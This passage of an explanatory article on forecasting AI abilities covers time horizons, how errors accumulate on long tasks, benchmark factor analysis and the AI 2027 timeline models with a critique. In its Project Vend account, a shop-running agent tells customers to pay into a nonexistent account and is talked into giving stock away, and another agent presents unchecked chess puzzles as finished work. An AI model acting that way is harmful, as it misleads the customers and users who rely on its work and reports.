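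*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, finds a wider gap at 80% success than at 50%. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Those estimates convert a general score of model ability into a time horizon, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Company staff who know their codebase also finish tasks sooner than METR's newcomers, which shortens the horizon in company data even if the agents are equally capable. Naam reports an estimate that this effect alone could shorten it up to tenfold, which could explain most of the gap at 50% success but not all of it at 80%.

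The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The time horizon averages over these differences. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

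### A shop, a speed contest and a game

Field tests give agents open-ended work that nobody has divided into separate tasks. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran *Project Vend*, in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and lost money overall. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced a plan to end the discount, but it was offering discounts again within days.

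The agent could explain why the discounts were a bad idea, so it didn't lack the knowledge, but its decision to stop them didn't last through later conversations. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, although reporters at The Wall Street Journal talked a similar agent in their newsroom into giving its stock away. All these models are more than a year old, but the improvement is still informative because some of it came from a checklist, which any shop could add, rather than from a better model.

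METR has measured long tasks by cost as well as by hours. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvement for equal cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The estimated horizons ran from $0 to $3,300, so at budgets beyond a few thousand dollars, a person achieved more than a model for the same money. METR calls the human figure very uncertain, and the trial predates GPT-6 Astra.

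In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player has to work out from its own moves what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan using rules it has only guessed. The first scores suggested a serious weakness in planning under uncertainty, but part of the weakness came from a harness that did not keep the model's earlier reasoning, which made it hard to follow even a good plan. GPT-6 Astra's later success at these games is evidence against the view that the best models still fail at working out unfamiliar rules. It is weaker evidence about running a shop, because the games don't include customers who argue and a bad move doesn't lose anyone money.

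### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. An agent that has a 1% chance of error at each step and never repairs a mistake has an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task correctly, a 50% chance at 69 steps and a 37% chance at 100. If the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, its chance is 80% at 223 steps and 50% at 693.

In both cases, the length for 80% success is 0.32 of the length for 50%. The ratio is the same for any constant rate of failure. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, suggested in 2025 that AI agents behave in roughly this way. Like a radioactive atom, an agent then has a half-life, and its chance of success halves with each further stretch of work:

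P(success) = 0.5^(t / T)

A model with a horizon T of 16 hours has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, a 25% chance on a 32-hour task and a 12.5% chance on a 48-hour task.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* checks this idea against newer models by comparing their 80% and 50% horizons. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had a ratio of about 0.3, as Ord's model predicts. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos the ratio has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means a flatter curve, on which success depends less on length. One way to draw such curves is to add an exponent k to Ord's formula:

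P(success) = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

Ord's constant rate corresponds to k = 1. A ratio of 0.2 gives k = 0.70, and a ratio of 0.04 gives k = 0.35. All three curves in the table use the same 16-hour horizon, so they differ only in shape.

| Length of task | Constant rate (ratio 0.32) | Models (ratio 0.2) | People (ratio 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 hours | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
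| 32 hours | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |

At twice the horizon, the three curves are fairly close, but at ten times the horizon, the human curve gives a 20% success rate and the model curve about 3%. The human curve is also the lowest on short tasks, so a low ratio isn't better in every respect.

Mineault and colleagues favour recovery from errors as the explanation, but some kinds of recovery don't flatten the curve. If an agent that errs on 1% of steps learns to catch nine in ten of its mistakes, its rate of lasting errors drops to 0.1% and its horizon grows tenfold, but its ratio stays at 0.32. The curve flattens only if the risk of failure falls as the work goes on, which happens when people learn from a task while doing it. Ten hours into a repair, a programmer knows which explanations have failed, spots the next mistake sooner and is more willing to give up a bad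 approach. Mineault and colleagues also mention sudden insight and coming back to a problem after a break.

By their account, models have improved mostly by making fewer errors per step, but their risk of error doesn't fall with experience as it does for people. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from four minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio barely changed.

Mineault and colleagues give an example of models failing to check their work. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but mostly filled it with illegal positions. One agent had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it kept writing them by hand even after several failures. A person with far less programming skill would probably have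 played one of the puzzles and noticed the problem.

### How far to trust the curves

The percentages in the table are much less certain than they look. METR's own formula also fits a ratio of 0.2, but gives 36% instead of 32% at 32 hours and 12% instead of 3% at 160 hours. Few test tasks are that long, so it is hard to tell from the data which formula is right. The ratio is also uncertain. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that makes the ratio 0.25 and lowers the table's 32-hour figure to 29%.

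Estimates of time horizons have wide margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled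 people, which might also affect the growth rate.

A flatter curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the agent never recovers from a mistake. For example, such an agent could face two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of 100 hours on one and four hours on the other. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% at about 2.8 hours and to 50% at about 13.8 hours, a ratio of 0.2, which is the same as the ratio for recent models. The human ratio could have a similar cause, if some of the people METR hired knew the relevant field and others didn't.

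Some of METR's data suggest that models fail partly by chance and partly because some tasks are beyond them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, five attempts at a task would have produced at least one success 97% of the time. With a third of the tasks out of reach, no number of attempts could have solved more than about two thirds. OpenAI's figures for monitoring and launching training runs show a similar division in real work. It is therefore worth testing an agent several times on shorter jobs of the same kind before giving it a 32-hour job, because repeated failures on those are a stronger warning than the length of the job.

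## Why are these abilities weak, and do the weaknesses go together?

Repeated failures on one kind of task show that a model can't do it today. Predicting what else the model will fail at, or whether its successor will do better, requires knowing why it fails. The three main explanations lead to different forecasts.

| Suspected cause | Where models should fail | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
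| Missing training data | Wherever people's thinking leaves no record | New kinds of data |
| Poor grading signals | Work that no program can mark | Better automatic graders |
| Architecture (the network's design) | Many tasks at once, in every model of that design | A new design |

### Thinking that leaves no record

Mineault and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models are weak at abilities that rarely show in what people write. A published argument seldom shows where its author doubted it, checked a source and started again. Some thinking stays private, some happens only once, like a sudden insight, and some happens in conversations that nobody records. The rarely recorded abilities they list include metacognition, cognitive flexibility and common sense, which covers knowledge of cause and effect.

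If they are right, more text of the usual kind won't help much. They propose recording people who think aloud, tracking where people look while they solve problems, and recording brain activity alongside behaviour, with about 500 hours of well-labelled brain data as a first milestone. Some results are encouraging. Rewarding correct intermediate steps has improved models' mathematics, and training on brain activity has improved audio and video models on some semantic and social tasks. These results show that such data can help, but not that a lack of it caused the weaknesses.

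Other 2026 results count against the explanation. In a paper dated 3 August, Mineault and colleagues used the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of models' poor flexibility, but within months GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect scores on them. OpenAI credits that model to advances in ordinary training methods. Metacognition may not need special data either. In the calibration research described earlier, a model already had information about its own uncertainty, and changing the reward was enough to make it express that information.

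### What a program can mark

A second explanation is that progress depends on where developers can use reinforcement learning. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that this works best when the model can make many attempts, start afresh each time, and have each attempt scored automatically. A coding exercise with tests meets all three conditions, while deciding whether a company should enter a new market meets none. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, applies the same idea to models that write excellent code but tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

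The pace of progress partly fits the idea that AI improves faster where work is easy to check. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a clear recent acceleration on three of four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and a general index of capability. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where checking is easy.

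The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code for a machine-learning problem, without outside tools. A program scores the result, so the reason can't be that answers are hard to check. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on this kind of task, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Clock reading is also easy to check, since a program could draw millions of clocks and mark every answer, yet the best model in early 2026 read clocks correctly only about half the time. Easy checking seems to make fast progress possible, but a developer still has to decide to work on the task.

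A task does not need an exact check either. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, trained copies of a small model with the same method, changing only the questions and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on mathematics problems, and a program marked its answers right or wrong. They trained another on ordinary chat requests, and a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human preferences, scored its replies. The table gives average scores calculated from the published results. General-Reasoner is an existing model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers.

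| | Mathematics and science | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Mathematics, exact marking | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| General-Reasoner | 47 | 73 | 48 |
| Chat, reward model | 46 | 69 | 70 |

Exact marking improved conversation, but the far larger set of checkable questions added almost nothing more. The chat-trained copy did as well in mathematics without seeing an official answer. Yin and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned something about correct reasoning from human preferences. A language model judged the conversation tests, which may favour a copy trained to score well with another AI judge, but that copy's advantage remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting.

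A judge can score a chat reply in seconds, but a long project may give no clear sign of success or failure until the end. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, rewards that are rare and hard to verify make training on long tasks stall or collapse. This is a plausible reason models handle fully described planning puzzles so much better than open-ended work. It also suggests the gap on open-ended work will shrink as developers find ways to score intermediate steps.

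### Is the design at fault?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that a system trained to predict text doesn't acquire a *world model*, an internal account of how things behave that it can use to predict the results of an action. He favours JEPA, a design that learns to predict a simplified description of a scene instead of every word or pixel. Other critics think models need explicit knowledge, such as rules they can apply exactly. Mineault and colleagues point out that earlier researchers tried writing the processes of thought into programs by hand but did not produce general systems that could scale up.

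The forum post *What LLMs lack* blames one flaw for weaknesses in planning, memory, learning during a task and ignoring irrelevant information. It argues that these abilities all require combining a lot of information, but a language model scatters information across tokens and chooses each next token from a summary of only a few thousand numbers. If so, the weaknesses should appear together, persist through ordinary improvements and perhaps disappear together when someone finds a better design.

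The post, written when GPT-4.5 was new, listed block puzzles among the things models could not do, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has since matched specialised planning programs on a set of problems that includes them. A commenter had already objected that models' control over their own thinking was improving, so the weakness need not be a fundamental gap. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* attributes models' failure at long multiplication to standard training, which teaches them to recognise patterns rather than follow a process. The failure also looks like a design flaw, though, because a model has to keep partial products and use them much later.

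The inability to learn after training is more likely to be a limit of the design itself. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can keep new knowledge only in notes or in its context. This is why GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. Weakness at physical prediction may also come from the design.

Another post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, accepts that training on any particular simple task would fix a model's failures on it, but objects that models with so much other training shouldn't need this. One of the post's examples is a sliding puzzle, and a later experiment with a sliding puzzle shows how such a failure can arise.

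### Too easy to solve

In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on this puzzle. Each training example listed the 16 squares of a random starting board, the moves a solving program made, and a full stop to mark the end. After a million examples, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorised them, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

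Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The cause was the choice of training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. Every complete solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model made the final move correctly in game after game. It failed only when a game started at that position, because it had not practiced starting there.

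The experiment supports an explanation based on training data, though not quite the one in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. The missing material was ordinary and easy to produce, but nobody had thought to include it. Answers to this puzzle are trivial to check, so being able to check them made no difference. Someone who blames the architecture could still argue that a system with a proper model of the puzzle would not need separate practice on easy boards.

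Someone who knew how Bhatia had chosen the boards could have predicted the failure, whereas judging by difficulty would have led to the opposite prediction. Developers of large models rarely publish enough detail about their training data for outsiders to make such a prediction. Their models also learn from far more varied material, so their blind spots are probably smaller and harder to guess.

### Do strengths and weaknesses move together?

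The three explanations each concern a single weakness. To find out whether weaknesses go together, researchers usually compare many models on many tests. They can use factor analysis, a method from psychology, to look for a few hidden scores that would account for most of the differences in the results. Suppose 20 models take tests in mathematics, coding and chemistry, and the ones that do well in one subject also do well in the others. A single number for each model, its general ability, would then account for most of the differences. If the models ranked differently in coding, each model would need a second number. A closely related method, *principal component analysis*, chooses each new number to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible.

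The first number captures more when scores are strongly correlated. If each pair of K tests has the same correlation r, where 1 means that scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no relationship, then

share of variation captured by the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With four tests and a correlation of 0.9, the share is 92.5%. With a correlation of 0.43 it is 57%.

Among people, correlations between different mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024). The median correlation between AI models' scores on two benchmarks is higher, at 0.73 in Epoch AI's collection, and it falls only to 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different fields.

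Epoch AI's late-2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component accounted for about half of the variation across a wide set of benchmarks. Every benchmark contributed positively to it. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance, but it had a recognisable pattern of high scores for computer use and low scores for vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

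*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to models from different periods. On four older benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This may mean that models are becoming more specialised. But the later group has only four models, and many scored near the maximum on some tests, which leaves little real variation to analyse.

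Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath general ability. But an average of about −0.25 is expected even without specialisation, because subtracting something close to the average of five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so when one is high the others tend to be low. The groupings are more informative than the negative signs. Hard mathematics was grouped with graduate-level science, and simpler arithmetic with coding.

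### Why the factors keep changing

Earlier studies have found one, two or three factors in AI models. Microsoft's ADeLe team explains that factor analysis can detect only abilities on which the models differ. If every model is guessing on a test of physical prediction, no factor appears for that ability. A factor may appear when one developer solves the problem, and it disappears once every developer has solved it. The population of AI models changes every few months, so its factors can change too, unlike the stable structure of human abilities.

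A single unusual model can also change the result. When Krakauer added DeepSeek V3 to an analysis of five benchmarks, the direction of the main component turned by 6.4 degrees, compared with one to three degrees for most additions. This slightly changed how much each benchmark counted towards general ability. Errors in the scores add to the instability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial noise, which makes it unclear when a higher rank reflects a real difference.

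Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged intelligence, although the ADeLe team thinks it inconsistent to believe both. The underlying abilities are factors, which describe how models differ from one another, while jaggedness is about how models compare with people. If every model is much better at chemistry than at reading clocks, they can all be jagged in the same way and still differ mainly in general ability. A dominant factor is therefore weak evidence that a shared weakness will shrink.

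### Does training one ability improve the others?

Like the hospital records described earlier, benchmark correlations show what occurs together, but a forecaster needs to know what would happen if a developer improved one ability. Release date is a confounder, since newer models are trained with more computing power and data and do better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on the five-benchmark set. A general factor remained, but it could still be the result of developers working on every skill at once.

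Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each improvement separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Training experiments can better distinguish them, because researchers choose what to train the model on.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) provides evidence for the deep world, at least within programming. After training on 1,700 coding tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On a benchmark of software projects that take hours to build, which the training had not covered, successes rose from one to five out of 20.

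Results across different fields are less consistent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two small models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The researchers examined one of the models and found that it used fewer strategies after training, an average of 2.66 per question instead of 3.24. On one coding question, the original model tried three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same efficient method every time. Cheng and colleagues argue that training makes some strategies more likely and others less likely, so it helps on new tasks that need the favoured strategies and hurts on those that need the neglected ones.

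If the deep view is right, general progress should shrink most gaps, and a forecaster needs separate estimates only for the exceptions. If the contingent view is right, each ability needs its own forecast, based on how much developers invest in it. The training results suggest the truth is in between, since gains spread reliably to similar tasks but unpredictably to distant ones. General progress is therefore a reasonable guide to progress on planning puzzles and on causal questions with definite answers, because both resemble the mathematics and coding that developers already train on.

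Calibration and vision need their own forecasts, preferably separate ones for each developer. The Claude Fable models had broad knowledge and excellent coding skills, but they made frequent wrong guesses and were clearly weak on 3D scenes. It is less clear whether open-ended planning needs its own forecast. The coding results suggest that practice on short tasks helps with longer ones, but in that experiment a program could check the answers to both the short and the long tasks.

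## How are gaps turned into dates?

Once forecasters know which abilities need their own forecast, they must estimate how long each gap will last. Most published dates come from one of three methods. Forecasters extend the trend of a score until it reaches the human level, judge how big an advance is needed to close the gap, or estimate when models will master a benchmark and then add time for whatever the benchmark leaves out.

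### Extending a trend to the human level

Extending a trend to a date requires at least two model scores on the same test and a human score. Khoja and Hiscott give these for SPACE, the set of spatial tasks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 43.8%, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 70.8%, and people averaged 88.9%. The models gained 27 points in 15 months, or 1.8 points a month. At that pace, models would gain the remaining 18.1 points in ten months and match the human average in June 2026.

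Scores seldom rise in a straight line, because the last questions are often the hardest and no score can pass 100%. Many forecasters therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which assumes that the odds of a right answer, p / (1 − p), grow by the same factor every month. GPT-4o's odds were 0.78, GPT-5's were 2.42 and people's were 8.0. The odds tripled in 15 months and must more than triple again to match people's, which would take until December 2026 at the same rate. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether a straight line or an S-shaped curve is right, and the choice moves the date by six months. On a different set of tests, GPT-6 Astra had matched people on flat layouts by September 2026 but still trailed them on 3D scenes.

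Time horizons have no maximum, so forecasters usually assume that they keep doubling:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of public models at 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, after 2.6 doublings, or in nine to ten months. At METR's earlier doubling time of seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* cites, it would take 18 months.

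Choosing which horizon to aim for is harder. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its appendix on dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

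One of their two models extrapolates the growth of the time horizon. In March 2025 the best model had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and they put the doubling time at 4.5 months. Jurkovic's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one and a half working months, ten doublings away. Lifland's was ten working years, about 16 doublings away. If the doubling time stayed constant, the horizon would reach those lengths in December 2028 and spring 2031.

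Both forecasters also gave a chance of 40% or more that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Jurkovic's target then falls in August 2027 and Lifland's in spring 2028, three years earlier than at a steady pace. After further adjustments, including one for AI that speeds up its own development, both medians were 2027.

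### Abilities with no trend to extend

If every model so far has scored at the level of guessing, the trend is flat and extending it never reaches the human score. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, argues more generally that extrapolation works well for tasks that models already do to some degree, but makes progress look slower and narrower than it will be for tasks that they can't do at all.

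Erdil cites a series of forecasts based on the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be good at tasks that a programmer could write a procedure for. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody could write a procedure for. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is a more recent case.

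Erdil would instead estimate a task's intrinsic difficulty, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers already have that much computing power, and on most tasks they have at least as much training data as a person sees, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found that method with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics.

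Suppose that developers have used 10³⁰ operations so far and will find a good enough method by the time they have used 10⁴⁵. That range spans fifteen tenfold increases, and suppose they are equally likely to find the method during any one of them. Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen and gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, but says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

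There is little evidence that every tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed. The resulting date is also for human-level AI in general, so it can't be used to predict when a particular gap will close. The argument does suggest an order, though. Evolution had far longer to refine human perception and movement than scientific reasoning, so AI should match people at science first. By the same logic, AI should match people on written causal questions before it matches them at predicting physical events.

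### Judging how big an advance a gap needs

Khoja and Hiscott's grading also does not rely on a trend. In October 2025 they went through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points under the Hendrycks framework and asked whether recovering those points would take ordinary engineering, a standard breakthrough or a paradigm shift. Ordinary engineering means steady improvement by known methods. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift is on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design and training method behind today's language models.

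| Gap | Evidence that they cite | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Fast gains on SPACE | Ordinary engineering |
| Predicting physical events | Models barely beat guessing, but general progress often lifts such scores | Probably ordinary engineering |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Most remaining errors seem to come from misread images | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing | A start-up's voice models beat those of much larger companies | Ordinary engineering |
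| Speed | Models become faster and cheaper every year | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory for images and sound | Fast gains on MindCube | Ordinary engineering |
| Invented facts | Claude models invented far fewer than GPT-5 | Ordinary engineering |
| Storing new long-term memories | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero | Standard breakthrough |

The evidence behind the grades varies widely in strength. SPACE and MindCube have measured trends. For physical prediction, the only evidence was the general observation that better models tend to improve at everything, and Khoja and Hiscott note that Yann LeCun and others think physical prediction may need a more fundamental advance. Comparing companies on invented facts shows that known methods can shrink that gap, but a company's lead may not last. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was giving wrong answers far more often than Gemini 4 Carbon.

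Khoja estimates a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These are personal estimates, and the article gives no calculation that leads from the grades to the dates. They depend heavily on the last row of the table, storing memories. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities and none for that one would score 90%, so no model can pass 95% until it can learn lasting lessons after training. The forecast is therefore largely a guess about when that breakthrough will arrive, and Khoja and Hiscott give only one example of a breakthrough that size, too few to estimate how often they happen.

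The two dates also imply that the yearly chance of reaching the threshold rises over time. A 50% chance over the first three years or so is about 20% a year. To get from 50% to 80% in the next two years, the yearly chance has to rise to about 37%. That makes sense if ordinary engineering needs a few years to close the other gaps, because an early breakthrough in memory would not be enough.

### Adding the gaps together

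Most real jobs need several abilities at once, so a forecaster has to combine the dates for separate gaps. Suppose a job requires closing three gaps that would take 6, 12 and 9 months. The job is 27 months away if developers have to close the gaps one after another, or 12 months away if they can work on all three at once. An overlooked fourth gap of 15 months would raise those figures to 42 and 15 months.

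Even when work on the gaps runs in parallel, a delay past 12 months is also more likely than it may seem. If three unrelated gaps each had an even chance of closing within a year, the chance of all three closing in that time would be one in eight.

The second model in the *AI 2027* appendix, called "benchmarks and gaps", adds the gaps one at a time. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research tasks, such as making training code run faster. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in spring 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what the best human could average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches that level in 2026.

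They then listed what an AI that had saturated RE-Bench would still lack. Each milestone adds a difficulty to the one before, so an AI has to pass them in order. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median size of each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
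| Time horizon | Tasks that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
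| Cost and speed | All this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The forecasters based these numbers on both data and judgement. For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the larger codebase as equivalent to a fourfold increase in the size of the work. That is two doublings, which would take six months at an assumed three months each. Lifland halved this to three months because nothing else about the task gets harder at the same time.

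To estimate the feedback-loop gap, Jurkovic measured how far models lagged on METR's messier tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, models reached a 60% success rate on the tidier ones 15 months before they did on the messier ones. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. Jurkovic expected the earlier milestones to close much of this gap and estimated three months. FutureSearch was less optimistic, partly because AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and would not have such frequent scoring on vaguer work.

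The model converts these months of progress into fewer calendar months because it assumes that AI will speed up its own development. It attributes half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's middle estimates, algorithmic progress is about 1.2 times as fast as in 2024 when RE-Bench is saturated and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. At those rates, 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. If RE-Bench is saturated around the start of 2027, the superhuman coder arrives around the end of 2028.

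The full simulation drew each number at random from a wide range. It gave a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's estimate for the time-horizon gap ran from 2 to 144 months, and the 80% intervals for the final date extended to 2044 for Jurkovic and beyond 2050 for the others. When the forecasters allowed for factors outside the model, such as politics and the economy, their medians moved to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. The year in the title *AI 2027* was one of the most likely single years, but it was earlier than all three adjusted medians.

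### The critique and the reply

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the model's code published a long critique. The sharpest objection was to the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The formula given earlier can never exceed 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months even if it starts at a billionth of a second. The curve also fitted METR's past data poorly once the model added the effect of AI on research.

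The physicist found that the simulation used saturation dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement, and didn't use the RE-Bench curve directly. The curve's ceiling was also an assumption. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data instead, RE-Bench appeared to be almost saturated already, at a score far below the best human's. The gap sizes were untestable guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, the physicist drew six defensible fits to METR's results. Their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

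Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thanked the physicist, paid a $500 reward for the errors found and agreed that the model might not need RE-Bench at all. They argued that the fitted curve must be wrong to level off at 0.5, because METR's own reference solutions to the tasks score 1.0. They also defended using judgement where data are missing, arguing that a forecast has to include every factor that matters, even those nobody can measure yet, and challenged critics to build something better.

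The reply is right that leaving out a gap amounts to estimating its size as zero, but the dates do depend heavily on judgement, as the critique argues. Lifland had already revised the model by then, mainly to account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, and the median had moved from December 2028 to March 2030 without any new measurement of AI.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, that lists of gaps have a poor record because people are bad at saying which abilities a task needs and discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The commenter said this list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that coding didn't need much of that ability, and that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal than RE-Bench. Lifland accepted that the history was a warning, since people once thought a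 machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

The model's "other" row partly addresses the objection by reserving time for gaps that nobody has named. It makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. There is no evidence about the right share, but it ought to be larger for work that is harder to describe than coding.

### From a list of gaps to one threshold

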